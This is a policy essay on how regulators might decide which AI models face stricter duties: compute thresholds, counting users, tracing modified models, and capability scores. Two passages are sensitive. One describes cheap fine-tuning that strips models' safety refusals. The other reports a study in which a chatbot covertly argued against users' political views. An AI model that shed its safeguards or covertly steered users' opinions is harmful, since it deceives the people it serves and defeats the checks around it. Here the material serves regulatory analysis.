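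The word "mainly" also left a loophole. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on a trillion biological tokens takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which exceeds the lower threshold. If the developer adds 1.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the data are no longer mainly biological and the general threshold of 10^26 applies instead, even though the model has trained on just as much biological data. A better rule would count only the operations used to train on biological sequences. It would also cover a large language model that used 1 percent of its 10^25 training operations on such data, which is reasonable if the aim is to find models that have learned a lot of biology.

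## Can a model's reach be counted, and what risk does it signal?

A model's reach is the number of people or businesses that use it. Unlike training compute, parameter count, dataset size and modality, it depends on what happens after release. A company can count the users of its own chatbot fairly accurately, but counting is much harder for a model that many other companies have built into their products. Reach also indicates a different kind of risk from those other properties, one that depends on wide use. A slight political bias, for example, matters only if a great many people talk to the model, whereas one user is enough for a cyberattack.

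### The EU's criteria

Annex XIII has two criteria about reach. Under the first, a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users. The second is the number of registered end-users, which has no set threshold.

The business criterion measures access rather than use. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires only that the model "has been made available" to a business, so a firm that opened an account and never sent a request would count. A bakery and a bank with ten million customers would each count as one user. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers without registering, so a very popular model could have few registered users.

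The EU AI Act does not make clear whether reach alone could put a model in the upper tier. Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 lets the Commission designate a model for its impact. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a widely used model without such capabilities could use that definition to contest a designation.

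### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU has more experience counting users under the Digital Services Act, whose strictest tier starts at 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this tier (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*).

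OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, it must assess and reduce risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, mental well-being, elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that it must undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data.

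Companies must publish their user numbers every six months, as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. Search Engine Land recorded OpenAI's first two figures for ChatGPT's search feature, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest.

| Six months to | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 11.2 million |
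| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The latest figure is about half of Google Search's 364 million and well above Bing's 119 million.

At that rate of growth, ChatGPT search probably passed 45 million monthly users in the spring of 2025, more than a year and a half before the stricter duties apply. OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold in October 2025. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’ under DSA* (2026) reported that the Commission hoped to decide by the end of March, but it did not decide until August. The difficulty was mostly legal, because the Commission had to determine whether a service that writes its own answers is a search engine, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explained.

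Deciding whom to count was also difficult, because OpenAI's figures cover only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine call these people "only a slice" of its users in the EU. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* for counting all ChatGPT users, since ChatGPT automatically determines when to search and does so for at least 46 percent of prompts. They would include people whose questions it answers from its training alone, because those people are also looking for information.

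Other companies' figures are just as ambiguous. The European Commission's *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs* gives the fashion retailer Zalando 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content, and only the larger number exceeds the threshold. WhatsApp's 51.7 million covers only its Channels feature, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Nearly all the numbers on the list come from the companies, and the Commission says it may still question how they counted.

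The designation covers ChatGPT as a product and doesn't put any of OpenAI's models in the AI Act's upper tier. For harms such as bad advice to teenagers, the product is usually the better target, because its instructions, search results and safeguards shape the answers as much as the model does. But the Digital Services Act can miss a model that reaches people through many small products. A model inside 200 apps with 500,000 users each could reach 100 million people without any of the apps coming near the threshold of 45 million users.

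### Counting the users of a model

A count for each model would close that gap. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how such a count could work. It defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a particular model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote. Counting indirect exposure would put almost every internet user within the reach of every major model.

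Their basic measure is the number of EU users who send a model more than N requests in a given period, such as a month. N should be higher than one, to leave out people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. How a company identifies users depends on how they get access:

- On a website or app with accounts, it counts registered users.
- On one without accounts, it counts internet addresses. This is less exact, because one person may use several.
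- For an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, it counts account holders. Counting access keys would be worse, because one customer can create many.

Whoever makes the model available to users would have to report the number of users, even if someone else developed the model. This would include a cloud company that hosts someone else's open-weight model and a large firm that runs a model for its own staff, but not individuals who run a model for themselves. Each month the companies would send the authority a spreadsheet with one line per model, and the authority would add up the figures.

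Röttger and colleagues would exempt companies with few users from reporting. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies. A model's reach would count towards systemic risk only at a much higher level, probably millions of users. They don't give exact values because nobody knows how many people use each model. They recommend collecting reports for several months before setting any. They also leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand these reports.

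They think public data can't replace the reports. They considered downloads from Hugging Face, a site that distributes open models, as well as search volume, social media mentions and academic citations. These measure popularity, but don't show how many people in the EU used a particular model last month or when its use has fallen. For example, one company might download a model once and serve it to a million people, while a hundred researchers might download it and never run it.

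It is hard to count a model's users with surveys because most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model answers them. The authority would also have to repeat a large survey every month or so, which would be expensive.

### A worked example

An invented example shows what such a count can miss. Two firms, Alder and Birch, host the same open-weight model. Alder's chat interface has 3 million EU users, and Alder also sells API access to one customer, a homework app called Quill with 2 million users. Birch's chat interface has 1 million users. Of these users, 400,000 use both chat interfaces, 300,000 use both Alder's interface and Quill, and none use both Birch's interface and Quill. The model's true reach is therefore 6 million minus 700,000, or 5.3 million people.

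| Who reports | Reported total | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3,000,001 | 2.3 million too low |
| Alder and Birch | 4,000,001 | 1.3 million too low |
| Alder, Birch and Quill | 6,000,001 | 0.7 million too high |

The extra 1 in each total is Quill's account with Alder. Unless Quill also reports, that account is counted once but represents 2 million people. Röttger and colleagues' method requires Quill to report, as in the last row. This corrects the undercount but counts 700,000 people twice, so the total is 13 percent too high. Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to be negligible, but they had no usage data to test this.

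An error of 13 percent matters only if the model is near the threshold. To correct it, the three companies would have to compare their customer lists, which would greatly reduce customers' privacy and make the count only slightly more accurate. The choice of N could easily affect the count more. If half of Alder's users sent only two or three requests a month, raising N from one to three would remove 1.5 million people from the count.

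The authority could also use one company's records to check another's. Suppose Quill reported only 20,000 users, but Alder's records showed 100 million requests a month from Quill's account. That would be 5,000 requests per user, far more than most students would send. This check works only when the authority knows who supplies the app, and a model that someone has downloaded or modified is harder to trace.

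### Do small effects add up?

Röttger and colleagues want to count users mainly because of biases in widely used models. A chatbot might tend to argue against AI regulation, repeat gender stereotypes, treat American customs as normal or give misleading answers about climate change. Each conversation may influence its user only slightly, but across millions of people the effects could shift public opinion. This could happen even if the model isn't advanced and nobody misuses it.

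They consider this risk less severe than the risk from dangerous frontier capabilities, because reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes". But they think the harm is "almost certainly materialising right now", whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic risks are.

The upper tier's duties are better suited to risks like weapons than to risks like bias. Protecting a model's parameters from theft does nothing about bias, though the duties to evaluate a model and report on its risks could cover both. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for providers concentrated on frontier capabilities. The draft listed discrimination and threats to democracy only as further risks to consider.

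Their argument assumes that a chatbot can gradually influence people who are using it for other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters from three US states. Participants first spent four weeks using a chatbot platform the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

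Velez and colleagues then treated one survey question, about a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a referendum. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support by about 1 percentage point in the chatbot's direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect was detectable on a finer, three-question scale, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

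Some of that difference probably comes from timing, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test about social media with the same participants, an effect of 0.168 standard deviations fell to 0.101 after three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about six times as large as the covert one.

Covert persuasion achieved little partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to get more people talking about the economy, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in that group never encountered it. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more.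 The weekly surveys also showed no clear sign of the effect growing over time.

These results are a reason not to treat a model's number of users as a measure of its political influence. That number includes everyone who talks to the model, but a bias on one subject affects only people whose conversations touch on it. Models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models in survey experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. Two models with 50 million users each could therefore have different effects on public opinion.

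But the experiment doesn't refute Röttger and colleagues, because they expect each person's views to change only slightly. If a third of voters used a chatbot and it shifted their support by 1 point, the result would move by about a third of a point. That could decide a very close vote, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. The real effect might be smaller, because a company would push everyone in the same direction and people who already agreed would have little room to move.

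The experiment also tested only one policy, with a chatbot instructed to be discreet. A bias that affected a model's answers on every political subject would come up much more often, though outside auditors could detect it more easily. Users rated even the discreet chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The experiment provides no evidence about gender stereotypes or cultural bias, which can appear in conversations that have nothing to do with politics.

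### Reach as a threshold

A model has no users until it is released, so a reach threshold is best suited to ongoing duties, such as audits, incident reports and monitoring for bias.

User numbers can fall as well as rise. In May 2025 the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult site that was below the threshold of 45 million users, and the site's extra duties lapsed four months later. The gaming platform Roblox is only 1.6 million users above the threshold. A model's status could change even more often if the authority reassessed it every month. Röttger and colleagues would keep a company in the reporting system until it can show that it no longer meets the reporting threshold, and a similar rule for models would prevent some of these changes in status.

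Reach is also easier to assign to a product than to a model. A company can replace the model behind its chatbot without users noticing, or run several models at once. If a chatbot with 60 million users divided them equally among three models, each model would have 20 million users, and a threshold of 45 million per model would cover none of the models. Companies rarely turn customers away to avoid regulation, so they are unlikely to stay below a threshold by limiting their total users, but dividing users among models is much easier.

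Reach is nearly useless as a guide to severe misuse. A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous even with one malicious user, and its developer might offer it to only 500 customers. A threshold of millions of users would miss that model and cover a popular but harmless homework helper. Röttger and colleagues propose reach as only one criterion among several, so they don't expect it to identify such models.

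Unlike training compute, reach shows how many people depend on a model. Suppose two models each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and 50 firms use one while 50,000 use the other. If a faulty update made both models give wrong tax advice, or if their developers suddenly withdrew them, the second would cause far more disruption. This is a good reason for the AI Act to count business users, since its criteria cover a model's impact on the market as well as its capabilities.

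Even dependence involves more than the number of users, because some could replace a model much faster than others. Ten thousand firms that use a model to draft newsletters could switch to a competitor in an afternoon, while twenty hospitals that had built the same model into their emergency departments might need months, despite being far below the 10,000 mark. Röttger and colleagues leave such critical uses out of their definition of reach. The Commission could still consider them in its overall assessment by asking what businesses use a model for and how quickly they could replace it.

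## Why is it hard to see how models are used downstream?

A regulator that wants to find out what businesses use a model for has to follow it after release, but the relevant information is scattered among companies with little reason to share it. In an invented example, a developer called Larch trains Heron, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold for the EU's upper tier. Larch lets anyone download the parameters. Nimbus, a cloud company, hosts a copy and sells access to it, and an insurer called Ferry uses that copy to draft decisions on travel claims. Tern, a small software firm, downloads Heron, fine-tunes it on old insurance claims, renames it Claimwise and sells it to Ferry's competitors. One of those competitors refuses a claim from a customer called Ana.

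| | Can see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Larch, the developer | How it trained and tested Heron; the number of downloads | Who runs the copies, and why |
| Nimbus, the cloud host | Accounts, bills, tokens processed; technically also the text | What Ferry does with the answers |
| Ferry, the insurer | Its requests, the answers and the decisions that follow | Most of how Larch trained Heron |
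| Tern, the modifier | Its own training data and its buyers | The claims, if buyers run Claimwise themselves |
| Ana, the end user | The refusal | That Heron had anything to do with it |

Larch knows the most about the model and Ana knows the most about the harm, but neither has heard of the other.

Contracts, privacy law and trade secrecy keep much of this hidden. Nimbus could read every claim that passes through its servers, but business customers often insist on terms that forbid this or make the host delete requests quickly. A travel claim may include medical records, and EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. Nimbus would struggle to justify keeping claims in case a regulator wanted to study them. Ferry may also treat its choice of model as a trade secret, and Nimbus doesn't want competitors to see its customer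 list. Most of these protections are worth having. Ana benefits when strangers can't read her medical records, even though the same rule makes a pattern of unfair refusals harder to notice.

EU law can make a developer responsible for uses it doesn't know about. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's repository is still the model's provider. Suppose Larch had supplied Heron only to an American company, which then sold a product built on it in Europe. Larch would still be the provider unless it had clearly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the American company would be.

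### Closed models and private copies

A developer sees the most about how its model is used when it keeps the model closed and sells access through an API. Every request then goes to computers that the developer or its cloud partner controls, so the developer can count requests, look for misuse and suspend accounts. But when the customer is a business, the developer does not see the people that business serves, and the business can remove names and other details from its requests before sending them.

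An open-weight model running on a private machine sends nothing back to its developer. In November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that such models are already widely used across the economy but that much of the use is "hard to track" (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without saying where it came from.

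A large deployment can be invisible in payment data. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of the Qwen models summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Neither Airbnb nor the food delivery company DoorDash has a commercial agreement with any Chinese developer or has paid one, so a measure of Chinese model use based on American firms' payments would record zero for both.

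DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. That count excludes families that cost less, and a small model can do a lot of work for $5,000. DoorDash also estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Counts of users or downloads would not show that degree of dependence.

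The committees needed document requests and briefings to learn this much about three companies, so their report is good evidence that heavy use can go unnoticed. They picked the companies themselves, however, so little can be inferred about how common such use is. The chairs also want to restrict Chinese models, but the tracking problem has little to do with China, since an American open-weight model on the same servers would be just as hard to track.

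### What companies publish

Researchers led from Stanford score AI companies each year on 100 items of information that the companies could make public. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave developers an average of 58 points and found nearly all of them opaque about downstream impact, among other subjects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and examined use in more detail. Companies earned 25 percent of the available points for usage data, such as how much a model is used and where. They earned 29 percent for impact, which includes the main products built on a model and its largest business and government customers.

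In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. This is a better sign of declining openness than the 17-point fall in the overall average, to 41, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter.

Six of the 13 companies, including Google, Meta and Alibaba, scored zero on usage data, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Writer, which sells models to businesses, got full marks. The index gives credit to a company that says it lacks a piece of information and names whoever has it. Writer and IBM both said their customers don't tell them enough about how the models are used. A high score can therefore mean that a company explained well why it lacks usage data.

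Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation in disclosure to companies' choices, since some disclose a lot and others almost nothing. That seems right for Google, which runs its own services and could publish usage totals now. It is only partly right for Alibaba, which could report on its own cloud customers but has no records of what Airbnb does with Qwen.

### Following downloads and family trees

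Public repositories also publish download counts, but these are a poor guide to how much a model is used. Hugging Face counts a download whenever someone's software requests certain files from a model's folder, so if a company's automated tests fetch a new copy of Heron 500 times a day, the count rises by 500 each day.

The site is more useful for tracing descent, because people who upload a modified model can state which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these records to reconstruct family trees among nearly two million models. It found that modified models often had more permissive licences than their parents, in many cases against the parent's terms, and that their documentation was shorter and more often came from templates. So a developer's conditions and warnings tend to disappear as others modify the model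 and pass it on.

A family tree covers only the models that people upload and label honestly. Tern sells Claimwise directly to insurers without uploading it, so Claimwise would never appear in Heron's tree.

### What developers learn from their own traffic

A company that runs its own chatbot has the conversations on its servers and can study them in bulk. Anthropic does this with a system called Clio. A Claude model summarises each conversation in a sample and leaves out personal details, then the software groups similar summaries and drops groups with too few people. Staff see the patterns without reading the chats. Anthropic's Economic Index matches these conversations to a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation. In its first report, from February 2025, about 37 percent of the conversations involved computer and mathematical work.

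OpenAI and several academic economists published a comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. They also used software to sort messages so that no researcher had to read them. By the middle of that year, over 70 percent of messages were unrelated to work and about 4 percent concerned programming.

The two companies have different customers, and the differences in how they define their categories can't explain most of the gap between 37 and 4 percent. A regulator who generalised from either study would badly misjudge AI use as a whole. Neither study includes anyone who runs Qwen or Heron privately.

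Even within one company, measured usage depends on which traffic the researchers sample. When Anthropic added business API traffic to its index in September 2025, it found that about 77 percent of that use consisted of handing the model a whole task, compared with around half in its chat app. OpenAI's study covered consumer accounts but not the API, so if Ferry used an OpenAI model for its claims, the study would not have included that use.

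Automatic classification works well for common subjects but badly for rare ones. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are serious attempts to plan an attack, and a classifier catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000 conversations. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be a real attempt. The same error rate would hardly affect an estimate of how many people ask for help with writing, but it makes the count of attack planning almost meaningless unless people check the flagged conversations.

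These studies also don't cover what happens after the model answers. Ferry's records with Nimbus would show that Heron drafted a refusal, but not whether an employee checked the draft or whether the customer appealed and won. For harms of that kind, the useful records are Ferry's own files.

### When a modified copy becomes a new model

Tern's Claimwise also raises the legal question of who is responsible for a modified model. The European Commission treats a downstream company as a provider if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

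A third of Heron's original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Tern fine-tunes Heron on 10,000 old claims of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), this takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^7, or 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the original compute, so Tern is far from becoming a provider.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took and may be unable to estimate it. The Commission then replaces the original's compute with the threshold for its tier:

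| Original model | Training compute | Limit if the modifier knows this | Fallback limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron, lower tier | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| A larger model, upper tier | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

Under this rule, a company that uses 10^23 FLOP to modify Heron is far below the limit if Larch has published Heron's compute, but at three times the fallback limit if Larch has kept it secret and nobody can work it out. Companies that modify models therefore have a good reason to prefer developers that disclose their compute.

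A company whose changes cross the threshold has to document only those changes and the data it used for them, and its copyright policy has to cover only that data. But if the original model was in the upper tier, the modified model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for systemic risk.

The Commission set the limit as a share of the original model's training compute because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed limit would have regulated companies that modify large models for changes that companies modifying small ones could make without being regulated. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the limit of one third and called the rule mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning may be changing that, since a company that used it on another developer's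 model as heavily as Cursor did for Composer 1.5 would probably exceed the limit.

Several small modifications can also add up. If three companies modify a model in turn, each adding 30 percent of the original training compute, none of them exceeds the threshold, but the final model has used almost twice as much training compute as the original.

### Small changes with large effects

The weakness of the one-third rule is that compute measures how much training a modifier did, and a little training can change behavior a lot. Pre-training gives a model its knowledge, including knowledge its developer would prefer it not to share. The developer then uses far less data to train it to refuse certain requests. Someone who wants to undo the refusals doesn't have to teach the model chemistry or hacking, since it has already learned them.

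In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, stripping the safeguards from a new open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars. The committee also reports that an American developer found this model can build complete cyberattack tools without help. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, $5,000 buys 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than a four-hundredth of the fallback limit for an upper-tier model.

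*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes two ways to measure the change in behavior itself.

The first compares ability scores before and after the modification, using the four abilities that Burden and colleagues chose for measuring generality. It adds up the differences, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. If Tern's fine-tuning raised Heron's reasoning score by 0.6 and lowered its comprehension score by 0.2, the distance would be 0.8. Successive changes in the same direction accumulate in the sum, so a regulator could measure the combined effect of the three companies that each added 30 percent.

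The second method compares the two models' answers question by question on multiple-choice tests. Some agreement is inevitable, because two good models will both get most questions right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose Heron and Claimwise each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 64 percent of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 1 percent, so they would agree on about 65 percent. If Heron and Claimwise agree on 85 percent, their similarity is about 0.57, where 1 means identical answers and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

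Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability scores, since the law defines general-purpose models by their breadth and the question-by-question method depends heavily on which tests an evaluator picks. For safety, this preference looks mistaken. A copy of Heron that no longer refuses dangerous requests can reason and write as well as before, so its ability scores would barely change. They recognise that a model's inclinations, and therefore its risk, can change while its abilities stay the same, but they leave measuring inclinations to later work. Until someone does that work, a regulator would do better to ask both models the same dangerous questions and count the refusals.

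The study is a proposal. It reports no measurements and sets no threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues consider a decision for policymakers. Its most useful contribution may be its account of why compute is a doubtful substitute for testing. Removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on which is being done. Different fine-tuning methods also get different results from the same compute. Storing the parameters less precisely can alter a model without any training, and better prompts and tools can improve its performance without altering it. The researchers suggest experiments that apply each common type of modification at several strengths and record how much the ability scores change. If compute predicted the change for some types, regulators could keep using it for those.

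There are too many modified models to test them all, and the one-third rule at least spares thousands of hobbyists from paperwork. But the Commission shifts responsibility away from the original provider above a third because that provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. This implies that a provider in the upper tier should foresee smaller modifications, and the cheap removal of safeguards is among the most foreseeable. Larch has no such duty, because Heron is in the lower tier.

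### Ways to see more

A host such as Nimbus could tell a regulator which models it serves, how many tokens each one processes and which industries its customers belong to, without revealing any claims. Röttger and colleagues want similar reports for counting users. A host can recognise an exact copy of Heron from a digital fingerprint of the file, but any fine-tuning changes the fingerprint. If Ferry rented bare chips and installed the model itself, Nimbus might know only that the chips were busy.

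The question-by-question measure could help identify renamed models. If Claimwise gives the same unusual wrong answers as Heron, that would suggest it descends from Heron but would not prove it, because distillation and shared training data can also lead two models to make the same mistakes.

Repositories could require uploaders to name the parent model and could pass download figures by country to regulators. Licences can also help. The House Committee on Homeland Security notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. The developers presumably want money, but they also learn from these agreements who their biggest users are, and a regulator could ask them for that information.

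The House chairs would put more of the burden on the companies that use the models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that their recommendations include a standard for where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", which lists the AI components inside a product. Ferry could write this list in an afternoon. But a competitor that bought Claimwise would have to rely on Tern to mention Heron, so the duty has to apply to every seller in the chain, with a penalty for omissions.

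Incident reporting starts with the harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting adverse events because even well-designed safety rules will not prevent every serious harm. They add that existing regulators could deal with many of the problems such reports reveal without new AI-specific powers. Investigators can sometimes identify the model afterwards. For example, the House committee cites public reports that whoever broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

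Ana is in a weaker position than a bank with a security team, because she can complain about the refusal but can't report that Heron caused it. Her complaint becomes useful only if her insurer has to say which model it used. Regulators also need usage data to interpret the reports they get. A model with 40 incidents would look more dangerous than one with ten, but if the first has 20 million users and the second has one million, their rates are two and ten incidents per million users.

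Through market surveillance, officials can inspect products already on sale without waiting for complaints. For example, an authority could send invented claims to several insurers and compare the decisions. If it found a problem, it could demand the insurer's records and use them to trace the model. This method suits products that anyone can buy, but it is much harder to apply to software that a company uses only internally.

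The most promising remedy for ordinary harms is probably a duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the model. Ferry knows what it uses Heron for and what happens to the claims, so it can record the model, version and supplier, keep logs for a limited time and report serious failures without giving claimants' medical records to Larch or Nimbus. The EU's AI Act already includes such duties for high-risk systems, including keeping logs for at least six months, but the EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026. The rules might not apply to Ferry anyway, because the Act's high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but doesn't mention travel claims.

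These measures don't detect a criminal who runs a modified copy of an open-weight model on their own computer. They won't file a bill of materials, and no host or developer sees their requests. Duties meant to prevent the worst misuse therefore still have to apply before the model is released.

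## Would capability tests or company size work better?

Duties that apply before a model's release need a trigger that regulators can check by then. Training compute meets this requirement, but it is only loosely related to danger. Regulators could instead test what each model can do and put the most capable ones in the upper tier. Or they could identify the companies that build the most advanced models and regulate how those companies behave.

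### Turning four tests into one score

Capability is the legal criterion for the EU's upper tier, but nobody has fixed a score that counts as high. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a way to set one. Their worked example uses four public benchmarks: MMLU-Pro for broad knowledge, GPQA-diamond for hard science questions, the most difficult level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval for short programming tasks. The method has four steps:

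1. Run many models on every benchmark and put the results in a table. The example has 33 models, with statistical estimates for a few missing results.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered results doesn't dominate.
3. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model.
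4. Choose a reference model on the borderline and use its score as the threshold.

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so a single weighted sum captured 69 percent of the variation in the table. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this sum as general capability. With the results written as fractions, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

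A model with average results scores about zero, and one with perfect results would score 4.90. GPT-4o, the reference model in the example, scores 0.99. In practice the enforcement authority would choose the reference model, because placing the borderline is a legal and political decision.

Each benchmark has between 23 and 26 percent of the total weight, so a plain average would rank the models in nearly the same order. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version of this average as a simpler option. It is probably better for a law, because a provider can check an average without a statistician.

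### What the example covered

Nine of the 33 models reached the threshold, including GPT-4o itself. The table shows six of the 33, with benchmark results in percent.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Score | Over 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2 | 66.2 | 95.2 | 97.0 | 3.11 | Not public |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 88.4 | 1.83 | No |
| GPT-4o | 73.5 | 43.9 | 47.6 | 90.2 | 0.99 | Yes |
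| Mistral Large | 69.7 | 41.9 | 55.6 | 86.6 | 0.94 | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2 | 35.9 | 45.2 | 82.9 | 0.52 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9 | 7.1 | 26.5 | 22.6 | −2.66 | No |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute at the EU's threshold, yet it outscored GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the threshold and scored lower than DeepSeek-V3. A capability threshold set between their scores would have covered DeepSeek-V3 but not Llama, while the compute threshold does the reverse. If the law is meant to cover the more capable models, a capability test works better in this case.

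DeepSeek-R1's result is plainly wrong. DeepSeek built R1 on V3 to improve its reasoning, yet R1 came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before submitting an answer. In the same table, Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scores 73.3 percent on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept with many known failures and say a real version would need to be much more rigorous.

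They also checked whether the ranking depended on the choice of benchmarks. Removing any one of the four reversed the order of fewer than 5 percent of model pairs, and removing two reversed between 6 and 10 percent. That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but less so about models near the threshold. Mistral Large missed the threshold by 0.05 points and would have reached it with a GPQA-diamond score 1.6 percentage points higher. Differences in how people run a test can easily be that large. For example, DeepSeek reported a GPQA result for V3 that was 4 percentage points higher than the one in this table.

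Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing models in stages, since running every test on every model would be wasteful. A model that scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. This step alone would have excluded 19 of the 33 models and none of the nine that reached the threshold, though R1 would have been among the 19. The remaining models would need at least 40 percent on GPQA-diamond and 45 percent on MATH to move on to the most expensive tests, in which a model works as an agent on software bugs and machine-learning tasks. They recommend two such tests but left them out of the worked example.

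### Do these benchmarks still separate models?

By early 2025, o3-mini's scores on HumanEval and MATH left little room for improvement. In May, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that HumanEval might no longer distinguish leading models, and they expected the same of MMLU-Pro soon. GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, with a best score of 71.7 percent.

Much of that room has gone. Qwen3.5-4B, the small Alibaba model, already does better than that. Even if it only equalled GPT-4o on MATH and HumanEval, its combined score would be about 2.2, well above the example's threshold. The model benefits from reasoning at length, but a threshold that excluded most models in early 2025 would now cover one that fits on a gaming computer.

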